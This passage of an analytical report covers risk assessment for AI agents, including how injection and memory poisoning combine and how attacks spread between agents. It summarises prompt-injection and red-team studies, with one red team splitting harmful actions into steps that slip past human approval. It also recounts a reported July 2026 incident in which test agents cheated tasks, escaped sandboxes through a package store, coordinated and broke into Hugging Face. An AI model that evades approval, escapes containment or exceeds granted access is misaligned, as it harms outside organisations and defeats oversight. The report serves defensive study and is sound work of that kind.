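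If labels are permanent, an assistant that reads outside mail every day will soon have untrusted notes on most subjects, so most of its sessions will need supervision. The company could restrict the assistant's memory to fixed fields, such as dates and the names of existing contacts, but the memory would then be less useful.

Memory can carry private data, as well as instructions, into later sessions. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an attacker gets an agent to store a confidential financial forecast. Three days later, the agent retrieves the forecast while writing an operations report for a user. A session can therefore have property B even without access to confidential files.

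The harm can also go unnoticed because the agent completes its task. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an imported note containing an instruction for an agent to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. In a later session, the user gets the summary she asked for, but with Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. No private data has leaked, so an assessor who looked only for the trifecta would miss the attack.

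### Common causes

Assessors usually multiply the failure rates of safeguards, because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company checks incoming mail, new memory entries and outgoing messages, and that each check misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of attacks.

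Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all three. For example, the checks might run on the same language model, which cannot recognise instructions written in a certain code. This cause accounts for 2 per cent of attacks. For each check to miss 10 per cent overall, it must miss about 8.2 per cent of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, the joint failure rate is

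0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05 per cent,

or about 20 times the first estimate. A fourth check with the same weakness would barely help, since the joint rate could not fall below 2 per cent. Halving the common cause would bring it down to about 1 per cent.

A common cause has the opposite effect on alternative entry points. Suppose each of three routes has a 5 per cent chance of success. If a fifth of the successes on each route came from one weakness that opened all three, each route would still succeed 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one success would be 12.5 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent if the routes were independent. The chance that all three succeeded would rise from about 0.01 to 1 per cent. Dependence therefore lowers the risk if one success is enough to cause all the harm, and raises it if serious harm requires all three.

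Attackers can make several defences fail together by searching for a message that gets past every check. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods. Willison reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences, and that human attackers defeated all 12. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The results show that a low miss rate against fixed examples can be misleading, but they do not show how often several defences fail together.

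### Likelihood and severity

Expected loss is likelihood times severity, but the average of a product is generally different from the product of the averages. Let L be the chance that a particular assistant suffers a compromise in a year, S the loss if it does, and E the average over all the company's assistants. The covariance of L and S measures whether they tend to be high together:

Cov(L, S) = E[(L − E[L])(S − E[S])].

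Multiplying out the brackets gives

Cov(L, S) = E[LS] − E[L]E[S] − E[L]E[S] + E[L]E[S] = E[LS] − E[L]E[S],

and therefore

E[LS] = E[L]E[S] + Cov(L, S).

Suppose half of the assistants have narrow access, with a 2 per cent chance of compromise and a loss of $10,000 if compromised. The other half have wide access, with a 10 per cent chance and a loss of $90,000. Multiplying the average likelihood (6 per cent) by the average loss ($50,000) gives $3,000 per assistant. The true expected loss is the average of $200 and $9,000, or $4,600, which exceeds the first figure by $1,600, the covariance between likelihood and loss.

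If the company protected the wide-access assistants better, so that they had the 2 per cent chance and the others had the 10 per cent chance, multiplying the averages would still give $3,000, but the true figure would be $1,400.

Both patterns are plausible. MITRE notes that wide permissions may make agents more attractive targets, which would raise likelihood and severity together, but companies often spend more on protecting their most valuable systems, which would lower likelihood where severity is high. The error comes from averaging likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them. Scoring systems that do this can hide the covariance, but an assessor who multiplies likelihood by severity for each assistant and then averages the results does not need it.

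### Spread between agents

A compromised assistant may pass a malicious instruction on to others. Let R be the average number of further assistants that each compromised one compromises directly. One initial compromise leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The result follows because everything after the first term is R times the whole series, so T = 1 + RT.

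Suppose a compromised assistant sends messages to 20 others before anyone notices, and each message has a 4 per cent chance of compromising its recipient. Each compromise then causes 0.8 more on average (R = 0.8), and the expected total is five, including the first. Halving the number of messages would reduce R to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7. If detection took twice as long, so that the assistant sent 40 messages, R would be 1.6. When R is above 1, this calculation no longer gives a finite total, and the expected number of new compromises grows until the attack starts to run out of vulnerable assistants.

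If an assessor rates 100 assistants separately and gives each a 1 per cent yearly chance of being compromised from outside, the ratings add up to one expected compromise a year. But if each compromised assistant goes on to compromise 0.8 others on average (R = 0.8), the expected number is about five. Adding the ratings would give the right total if each included the chance of being compromised by a colleague's assistant, but that chance depends on all the other assistants, so an assessor can't estimate it by testing one alone.

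Outbreak sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further compromises follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, 45 per cent of initial compromises spread to no other assistant when R is 0.8. A few large outbreaks bring the average up to five, so a company that had seen several incidents end quickly could easily underestimate R.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes four levels of injection that fit this model. An injected instruction may last for one session, persist in an agent's memory, pass directly to another agent, or spread through a store that many agents share. Memory can raise R by giving the instruction more time to spread, and a shared store can raise it by exposing many agents at once. McKerchar recommends inspecting content at each level but gives no estimate of R.

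### Secure parts and insecure wholes

In the 1980s, researchers working on computers that held both secret and public information studied a property called noninterference. A system has this property if nothing its secret users do affects what its public users can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that connecting systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it.

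A small device shows how connecting secure points can cause a leak. It takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit r. It sends r to a secret output and H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ r to a public one. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The public output looks like a coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the secret bits. Suppose someone now connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that H₂ equals r. The public output becomes

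H₁ ⊕ r ⊕ r = H₁,

because a bit combined with itself gives 0. The device now publishes its first secret, although every part works as designed and the new wire joins only secret points.

The wire creates feedback, in which a system's output returns as its input. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, analysed a family of related security properties. These generally survive when systems are placed side by side or one feeds into the next, but generally do not survive feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and found a way to preserve it with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a different property, restrictiveness, that survives when systems are connected. Whether secure parts make a secure whole therefore depends on the property and on how the parts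 are connected.

Agents read the results of their own tool calls, their own notes and other agents' replies, and this feedback puts them in the difficult case. But the theorems apply to systems that already have noninterference, and a language model in which any input can influence any output does not have it. The older work is a reason to distrust component certificates for agents, but it does not prove anything about a particular product.

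Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that share their capabilities can reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. This happens when the forbidden capability f requires both u₁ and u₂, and each agent has only one of them. Spera models this with hypergraphs, whose arrows can start from several capabilities at once. In an ordinary graph, each arrow leads from one capability to another, so showing that f requires both would take an extra node to represent the combination.

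The proof is correct, but Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, and security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine privileges. Spera also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tool sequences from two benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such steps therefore seem common in agents' work, but the figure does not measure how often the combined result is dangerous. A provisional patent covers the method, so Spera may have a commercial interest in it.

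In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the broader conclusion that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it is dangerous. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous means predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. With fixed limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can make the prediction, but it may need an impractical amount of computation. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

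This rules out a test that works for all agents, but not a proof about a particular restricted one. For example, if an assistant has no way to send anything out, it cannot email a file to a stranger, and establishing this does not require predicting its reasoning.

*Position* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, makes the stronger claim that the arrangement of the agents, rather than the properties of each agent, governs the system's behaviour. Non-compositionality shows only that safe components are not always enough to make a system safe. Better components may still reduce the risk. For example, lowering each assistant's chance of obeying a malicious message from 4 to 2 per cent would halve R without changing who talks to whom.

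Software engineers have long faced the same problem with features that work alone but fail together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to their work on combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations trigger. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any two features, and 12 can do so for any three. Tests of pairs could miss the trifecta, which needs three conditions. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so testers would have to repeat each test many times.

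### When the sum is wrong

The same list of ratings can produce a total that is too high or too low, depending on what the assessor assumes about the events behind the ratings.

| Assumption | Sum of the separate ratings |
|---|---|
| Each event causes its own loss, and its rating includes every way it can happen | Correct expected loss |
| Several routes lead to the same harm, and one is enough | Too high if routes can succeed together |
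| Each rating shows how much risk would disappear if one necessary condition were removed | Too high, because it counts the same harm repeatedly |
| Ratings cover only attacks from outside, but compromises spread | Too low |
| Two failures together do more damage than the same failures apart | Too low |
| The harm needs several conditions, and the assessor rates each alone | Too low, and possibly zero |
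| Some ratings are chances of an event and others describe a safeguard or a design | Meaningless |

An assistant might have a 5 per cent chance of receiving a malicious email, a filter that misses 10 per cent of such emails, and a 100 per cent chance of having access to private files. Adding these percentages gives 115 per cent, which is not a valid probability.

Several mechanisms can also operate in one company. Suppose a company has the three entry points at 5 per cent, the three checks that each miss 10 per cent, and an R of 0.8, and that each year's successful entries count as a single attack. An assessor who added the entry points, multiplied the miss rates and ignored spread would expect 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015 compromised assistants a year. Including overlap, the common cause and spread raises the estimate to 0.143 × 0.0205 × 5, or about 0.015, which is 100 times as many. The common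 cause and spread account for nearly all of the difference, and the overlap between entry points lowers the result by only 5 per cent.

With no common cause and an R of 0.1, the full calculation would give 0.00016, and the simple method would be almost exactly right. The formulas are the same in both cases, so to find out which case applies, the company would have to measure how often its checks miss the same attack and how many other assistants a compromised one reaches. Controlled experiments have begun to measure some interactions of this kind.

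## Controlled experiments on combined weaknesses

To find out whether two weaknesses make each other worse, an experimenter has to test an agent with neither weakness, with each one alone, and with both. Testing only the combination can show that an attack works but not that the weaknesses interact, because the attack might have worked almost as well with just one of them.

### Designing a test of interaction

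Suppose testers want to know whether a false memory makes the office assistant more vulnerable to malicious email. In half of the trials, an email contains a hidden instruction to send a private file to an outsider. In half of the trials with the instruction and half of those without it, the assistant's memory contains a false note saying that the employee trusts the outsider's address. The table gives invented rates at which the file leaves the company.

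| | No false note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 1% | 4% |
| Malicious email | 10% | 40% |

The note alone adds 3 percentage points to the starting rate of 1 per cent, and the malicious email alone adds 9. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 13 per cent. It is 40 per cent, so the interaction is

40 − 10 − 4 + 1 = 27 percentage points.

On a ratio scale, however, there is no interaction, because the note multiplies the rate by four whichever email the assistant reads. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim of interaction means little without a stated scale. Percentage points are more useful for counting leaks. Over 1,000 runs, removing the note would prevent 300 leaks if the email were malicious and 30 if it were ordinary. Some interactions appear on both scales, as would happen if the note raised the rate after ordinary emails but lowered it after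 malicious ones.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a single rate, because its estimate combines the sampling errors of all four cells. With 200 independent trials per cell, the 27-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way at 95 per cent confidence. An interaction of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Repeating one email 200 times gives a precise result for that email but little information about others.

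### The same attack through two surfaces

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist an attack through one surface also resist it through another. They ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They placed the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the criterion for success stayed the same.

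Averaged over all models, the attack succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time through tool outputs and 31.5 per cent through descriptions. The rates varied widely between models, as the selection in the table shows.

| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
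| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the second most vulnerable of the 13 models through tool outputs and the third least vulnerable through descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two surfaces. If the rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one surface barely predicts its rank on the other.

The count weights narrow and wide differences equally, and chance can easily reverse a close pair. But chance cannot plausibly explain the opposite results for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1. Sakib and colleagues also compared two statistical models of all 6,830 attempts. The one that let the effect of the surface differ between language models fitted far better. The test statistic was 1,036, whereas a value of around 12 would be typical if the surface affected every language model in the same way.

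This experiment tests the interaction between the model and the surface. No trial put the malicious text in both places, so the results cannot show whether two compromised surfaces are more dangerous than one. A second copy might make the model more likely to obey or make the attack easier to recognise.

A company choosing a model should test it on the surfaces that its own assistant exposes. Results from three groups of tasks correctly predicted a model's weaker surface on the fourth in 40 of 52 cases. Knowing only how other providers' models behaved did not help. Testing five tasks on both surfaces provided about 73 per cent of the benefit of knowing the weaker surface in advance.

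The same study tested combinations of surfaces and defences, using three models on the banking tasks. One defence, "spotlighting", marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

| Defence | Tool output | Tool description | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
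| Filter the available tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request lowered the attack success rate by 7.7 points for tool outputs and raised it by 3.5 points for descriptions, an interaction of 11.2 points. The comparison has no margins of error, so the rise may be due to chance. Still, a tester who tried the defence only on tool outputs would have missed its failure to protect descriptions. The filter stopped both attacks, but it also withheld tools the agent needed.

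A smaller experiment outside AgentDojo gave mixed support. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable to attacks through descriptions, and GPT-4.1 to attacks through outputs. Attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 25 per cent of the time through outputs and 75 per cent through descriptions, reversing its earlier result. Each model faced only four scenarios, repeated five times at a setting that reduces random variation, so the repetitions added little information. The reversal suggests that a model's weaker surface may depend on the task or the wording of the attack. Sakib and colleagues used one main attack text and acknowledge that their results may not hold for others.

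### Policy and attack text

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a file-management agent with simulated tools. The agent's memory contained a forged record telling it to delete files that it was supposed to preserve. The system instructions were either permissive, with no ban on deletion, or strict, with read-only access and an explicit ban. The forged record used either one fixed text from earlier tests or one of ten new texts. Leong ran 200 trials for each combination of instructions and text type on each of five models, 4,000 in all, and counted how often the model issued a command to delete.

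| Model | Strict policy, new texts | Permissive policy, new texts | Strict policy, fixed text | Permissive policy, fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 40.5% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0% | 7% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For o4-mini, the permissive policy made no difference with the new texts but added 55.5 points with the fixed text. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it added 7 points with the new texts and 24 with the fixed text, an interaction of 17 points. The effects of the policy and the text are therefore not additive, and they differ between the models.

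The result is less striking on a ratio scale. Under the fixed text, the strict policy cut o4-mini's rate to 42 per cent of its permissive level. The new texts alone cut it to zero. Multiplying these reductions predicts the zero rate that Leong observed with both. The same calculation works for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The data are therefore compatible with two protective factors that each reduce the rate by a fixed proportion, although this is a weak test because so many of the rates are zero.

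Leong describes the other three models as "at floor", meaning that their rates were too close to zero to show an interaction. If a model never issues the command, the experiment cannot show whether a permissive policy would make a successful attack more likely. If a model's true rates were 0.1 per cent with either condition alone and 1 per cent with both, 200 trials per cell would produce an average of 0.2 commands in each single-condition cell and two in the combined cell. That tenfold difference would be very hard to detect with so few commands. GPT-4.1 is a borderline case because it issued 17 commands (8.5 per cent) in one cell and none in the other three.

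A floor result applies only to the conditions tested. GPT-4.1-mini issued the command in one of 200 trials in the riskiest cell of this experiment, but in all 150 trials of an earlier test that presented the messages differently. The earlier rate was at the ceiling, so an additional weakness could not have raised it.

Leong describes other problems with the design. The strict and permissive conditions used different user requests as well as different system instructions, so the effect attributed to policy may come partly from the request. Separating the two would require varying them independently, which would double the number of cells. Each model also went through the four cells in the same order, so any change in the online service during the test could look like an effect of the conditions. The ten new texts covered only two of the ten attack strategies in the larger set they came from.

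Leong's revised paper also withdraws several claims from the first version, published in August 2026. No data or code accompany the revision, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

A later test crossed four sets of attack texts with two ways of presenting the messages, using eight models and 250 trials per cell. With one set of texts, changing the presentation raised Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate from 19.2 to 54.8 per cent but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 28.8 to 5.2 per cent. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, this interaction between model and presentation does not depend on the choice of scale. The presentations differed in several ways, including the number of turns and the wording of the final request, so the test doesn't show which difference was responsible.

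As a control, Leong also asked each model to carry out deletions that the user had authorised. Under one presentation, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview carried out none of 50 authorised deletions. Its zero rate for malicious deletions under the same presentation is therefore not evidence of security.

### Effects that add up

Some combinations in Leong's experiments were close to additive. In one series of tests, Leong told models to inspect their context for forged claims of authority before acting. The instruction was either short or long, and the long version listed warning signs. Both versions ended by asking for a report, and in some tests they also told the model to proceed with the user's request. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini then issued the deletion command in 150 trials.

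| | Report only | Also proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 7 | 49 |
| Long instruction | 80 | 127 |

Telling the model to proceed raised the rate by 28.0 percentage points with the short instruction and 31.3 points with the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it multiplied the rate by seven in the first row and by only about 1.6 in the second. The effects therefore added together here, instead of multiplying as they did in the invented example of the false note.

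The longer instruction listed more signs of a forgery, yet the model issued more deletion commands when given it. Designers who combine several sensible-looking safeguards in one prompt therefore cannot assume that each addition will help. This result comes from one model and ten versions of the forged record. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 issued no deletion commands in any cell, so their results don't show how the parts of the instruction combine.

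The definition of failure can change the results more than the conditions do. In a separate experiment with 29 models, Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. The average failure rate was 1.2 per cent if the command had to name the protected folder, 12.9 per cent if it could also name a folder containing the protected one, and 20.2 per cent if any deletion command counted. Leong chose the middle definition after seeing the data. The choice is sensible, since deleting the outer folder would normally delete the protected one too, but a definition chosen beforehand gives stronger evidence. A test of interaction could give different results under the three definitions if a condition changed which folder the model named.

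### Chains of acceptable steps

Other experiments test whether agents will complete a harmful sequence when each step looks acceptable. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 such cases, each with a chain of two to six tool calls. In one, a series of ordinary file operations destroys the only copy of an important document. An automated check in a test environment first confirmed that every call would run.

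Eight agents then faced the last step of each chain, where an attacking model could adapt its request over up to three turns. The average attack success rate was 80.0 per cent after the first turn and 91.2 per cent after the third. The agents clearly refused in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that these agents could be led to finish a harmful chain in the test environments.

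The test is weaker evidence about the chain as a whole, because the agents did not carry out the earlier steps. Li and colleagues gave them an artificial conversation history in which those steps had already happened, so the success rate is conditional on that history. If an agent would have refused an earlier request half the time, a real attacker would succeed less often than the reported rate suggests. Li and colleagues reply that someone who had taken over an account could fabricate such a history. That is possible in some systems, but a stranger who can only send email to the office assistant does not have that access.

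The closest thing to a control is a comparison on 390 cases. The full method succeeded in 95.1 per cent of them, while a single request for the same final goal, without the history, succeeded in 72.8 per cent. The full method therefore added 22.3 percentage points, but the chain was unnecessary in many of the cases where it worked.

Even that gap can't be attributed to the history alone, because the single request also gave the attacker only one turn, while the full method allowed several attempts. Across the eight agents, the extra turns alone raised the average success rate by 11.2 points. To separate the two effects, testers would need to compare one attempt with three, each with and without the history, and keep the final requests the same across all four groups.

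The judging adds some uncertainty because GPT-4.1 planned the chains, conducted the attacks and decided whether they had succeeded. Li and colleagues argue that this made the scoring more consistent, but they acknowledge that other judges and human checks are needed. A judge from the same model family as the planner might repeat the planner's mistakes about what counts as harm.

The method was less successful with working file and browser tools, where the attacker did not know in advance what data the system held. On 32 tasks, attacks with prepared chains succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for attacks that the model improvised. Preparation seems to help, but the difference is only about seven tasks.

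### Defences against repeated attempts

Li and colleagues also tested five defences on GPT-4.1. The value of two of them, a reasoning prompt and ToolShield, can depend on how persistent the attacker is. The reasoning prompt tells the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call. ToolShield, developed by other researchers, gives the agent safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments.

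| Defence | Attack success after one turn | Attack success after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning prompt | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The reasoning prompt reduced attack success by 28.8 points after one turn but by only 6.7 after three. Testers would therefore have ranked it above ToolShield after one turn but below it after three. The comparison includes the attack with and without each defence at both stages, so it measures the interaction between defence and persistence. Attackers' knowledge of the prompt does not explain the weaker protection. When Li and colleagues showed the attacking model the exact defence text and told it to get around it, success after three turns was 7 to 10 points lower than for an attacker that had not seen the text. The informed attacker tended to abandon the natural-looking conversation that had made the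 original attack effective.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of testing to 644 cases in 28 environments. In two of the benchmark's five attack types, including chains of acceptable tool calls, the user is the attacker. In the other three, including memory poisoning, the attacker controls material the agent reads, which is closer to the office assistant's situation. The attacking models adapt to what the agent does, which makes the tests more realistic than a fixed set of malicious texts.

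Jiang and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested remained vulnerable, and that defences designed for single exchanges often failed against longer attacks. These findings show that long attacks work, but they alone do not show how much each stage contributes. Measuring that requires running the later stages without the earlier ones. For an attack that gradually shifts an agent's goal, testers could remove one piece of planted content at a time and see whether the success rate falls steadily or drops sharply when a particular piece is missing.

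### Storage and later use

Jiang and colleagues include both stages of a memory attack, storage and later use. Leong starts at the second stage, with a forged record already in memory, and so measures how often that record leads to a deletion command.

The second stage needs its own comparison. With one fixed attack, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro all issued the deletion command in 100 per cent of 150 trials. When the record made the same request without the false claim of authority, the rates were 0, 36 and 62 per cent respectively. The claim therefore added 100 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 38 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which often obeyed the record without it. An assessor who saw only the results with the claim would think it mattered equally to all three models.

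Multiplying the average storage rate by the average rate of later use works only if the second rate is conditional, meaning that testers measured it on the content the agent actually stored.

| Kind of email | Chance of storage | Chance of use once stored | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Subtle | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Simple average | 50% | 45% | 8.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.50 × 0.45, or 22.5 per cent, which is more than twice the true rate of 8.5 per cent. The estimate is too high because the agent rarely stores the emails that would be most effective later. Nine out of ten stored notes come from subtle emails, so the rate of use among stored notes is only 17 per cent. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.17 gives the correct 8.5 per cent.

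Multiplying the averages could also give too low a figure, for example if plausible emails were both easier to store and more persuasive later. Testing both stages together avoids this problem. Testers who can run only one stage at a time should at least use the notes from the first experiment as the material for the second.

Combining Leong's rates with storage rates from another benchmark would not meet this condition. Leong wrote the forged records directly, whereas an assistant that receives an email might summarise it, leave out its false claim of authority or refuse to save it. The models, memory systems and later tasks would also have to match.

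### Messages from trusted parties

An experiment on how compromise spreads between agents has to measure whether a compromised agent compromises others, and whether those agents compromise more. Testers would need a comparison group in which the first agent is not compromised, because the others may make the same harmful mistake without any malicious message. They would also have to record how many agents each agent contacts, because they need that number to convert a success rate per message into R, the average number of further compromises each compromised agent causes.

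Leong did not run a controlled experiment on combined weaknesses, but one test is relevant to a single step of the process. A monitor outside the language model accepted only properly signed records and limited each deletion to the files covered by a digital token. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records. In the other 600 trials, no file outside a token's limits was deleted. These results mainly show that the software worked as designed, since its rules left nothing to the model's judgement.

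The monitor could not detect when a properly authorised request was not sensible. A deputy with a valid token caused deletions within the permitted limits in 31 of 42 trials. Messages from a colleague's compromised assistant might pass the same kind of check if the assistant had valid credentials.

The deputy caused a deletion, but the test does not show that the agent then sent a malicious request to someone else, so the figure of 31 in 42, or 74 per cent, is not an estimate of how often one assistant compromises another. If the same rate applied to messages that passed on a compromise, an assistant that contacted only two others would have an R of about 1.5. Restricting the files that each token covers would reduce the damage from each compromise, but it would lower R only if it also restricted the messages that an agent could send.

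### From test environments to working systems

The effect sizes in these experiments may not carry over to working systems. Simulated tools make it safe to test deletions and payments, and they let experimenters start every trial from the same conditions. But they may leave out permission checks, delays and alerts that would stop an attack, or add simplifications that make the attack harder. Attacks succeeded less often when Li and colleagues moved to working tools, but the attacker also had less information, so either or both changes may have caused the drop.

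Many of the models tested are no longer their developers' latest. Newer models may be more resistant, and Leong found that later releases often did better against the fixed attack. However, although GPT-5.5 issued no deletion commands under that attack, five rewordings of it succeeded in 81 to 100 per cent of trials. Sakib and colleagues' main comparison and Leong's crossed test of policy and text used prepared attacks that did not adapt to the model's responses. The low success rates in these tests are therefore poor estimates of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

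Crossed designs also require many more trials as conditions are added. The three conditions of the lethal trifecta have eight combinations, so a company running 200 trials of each would need 1,600 to test one model against one attack. It could avoid most of that work by first confirming that the attack is impossible when any condition is missing, then using the remaining trials to test versions of the full combination. For example, it could compare an assistant that can email anyone with one that can email only colleagues, and test each with and without persistent memory. Running 200 trials of each of these four versions would show whether memory makes unrestricted email more dangerous in the system it plans to use.

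## Red-team findings and real incidents

An experiment can test only the combinations of weaknesses that its designers thought of. Red-team exercises, in which authorised attackers target a working system, and real incidents also expose combinations that nobody planned to test. But they have no comparison groups, so investigators can usually infer what would have happened without a particular weakness only from the order of events and from how the system works.

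### A year of attacks on deployed agents

When Microsoft expanded its taxonomy in June 2026, it summarised what its red team had found in 12 months of attacks on deployed agents. The team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. Some reviewers received so many requests that they became less attentive. Some systems did not reliably ask for approval, and the team could influence whether they did. The team also split harmful actions into steps that did not clearly need review individually, although their combined effect did.

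The office assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose it asks the employee to approve a new contact on Monday, a shared folder for that contact on Tuesday, and a tidy-up that moves the budget into the folder on Wednesday. She approves all three because each request looks ordinary. An outsider can now read the budget, although the assistant never asked her whether he should. Telling her the combined result of the three steps would probably have prevented the leak. Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the agent's actual tool calls, because the agent's own description of them can be misleading. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

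Indirect prompt injection was the red team's most reliable way in, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning. One successful injection was enough, because the agent carried the planted instruction into later sessions. The combined attack passed through outside content, the model, memory, the model again and then the tools. Preventing outside content from entering memory as an instruction would have stopped the combined attack, but an injection that acted immediately would still have worked.

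Many of the most damaging attacks began with the agent revealing its tools or how its controls worked, often because the red team asked. Microsoft notes that attackers could have gathered some of this information from outside, so preventing the disclosure might only have delayed the attacks. In several exercises, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after the agent was started.

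Microsoft reports that human approval failed at "very high frequency" and that injection and memory poisoning succeeded at "high frequency". The summary does not give the number of systems, attempts or failures, so "high" could mean 40 per cent or 90 per cent. The team also says it frequently combined two attacks, but this partly reflects how it likes to work and does not show that the combination succeeded more often than either attack alone. The findings are strong evidence that these chains work against deployed agents, but weak evidence of how often less skilled attackers would complete them.

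### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the email attack that Kim and colleagues cite, also needed nobody's approval. It became public in 2025 and targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the attack, the model connected the three conditions of the lethal trifecta: incoming email, data that the assistant could read on the user's behalf, and a channel to the outside.

Removing any of the three conditions would have stopped the theft, but an office assistant that cannot read mail or company documents is of little use, so the outgoing channel was the most practical one to remove. If the assistant's output could not have triggered a connection to an unapproved server, the email might still have misled the model, but the data would not have reached the attacker. Training employees to be careful would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on anything they did.

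EchoLeak is evidence that the chain worked on a widely sold product, but it does not show how many companies lost data. A year later, MITRE still graded indirect prompt injection as "Demonstrated", one grade below use in a real incident. However, Kim and colleagues list attackers' use of web agents to reach personal bank accounts among recent incidents. Either MITRE's grade is out of date or the two sources apply different standards of proof.

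### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being instructed to. Their test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

Two investigations published in August reconstruct the attack: an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

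OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. They could download software packages from an internal store. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. It began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

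| July 2026 | Surface | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | The task | Agents that could not solve their tasks as intended looked for ways to cheat |
| 8 | A shared tool | Agents reached the internet through the package store and left messages for one another in it |
| 9 | Other agents | One agent with a large budget began assigning work to others |
| 10 | Other people's credentials | An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them |
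| 11 | Hugging Face's data processing | A malicious dataset made a server disclose its own credentials, and agents later ran commands on such servers |
| 11–12 | Hugging Face's internal permissions | Agents used stolen credentials to gain administrator-level access and copy private data |

METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

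For estimating likelihood, the attack is closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures, because the 700 participants read the same board and most ran on the same model. The attack path also crossed systems belonging to several organisations, so testing only OpenAI's sandbox or only Hugging Face's servers could not have revealed it.

### Warnings before the attack

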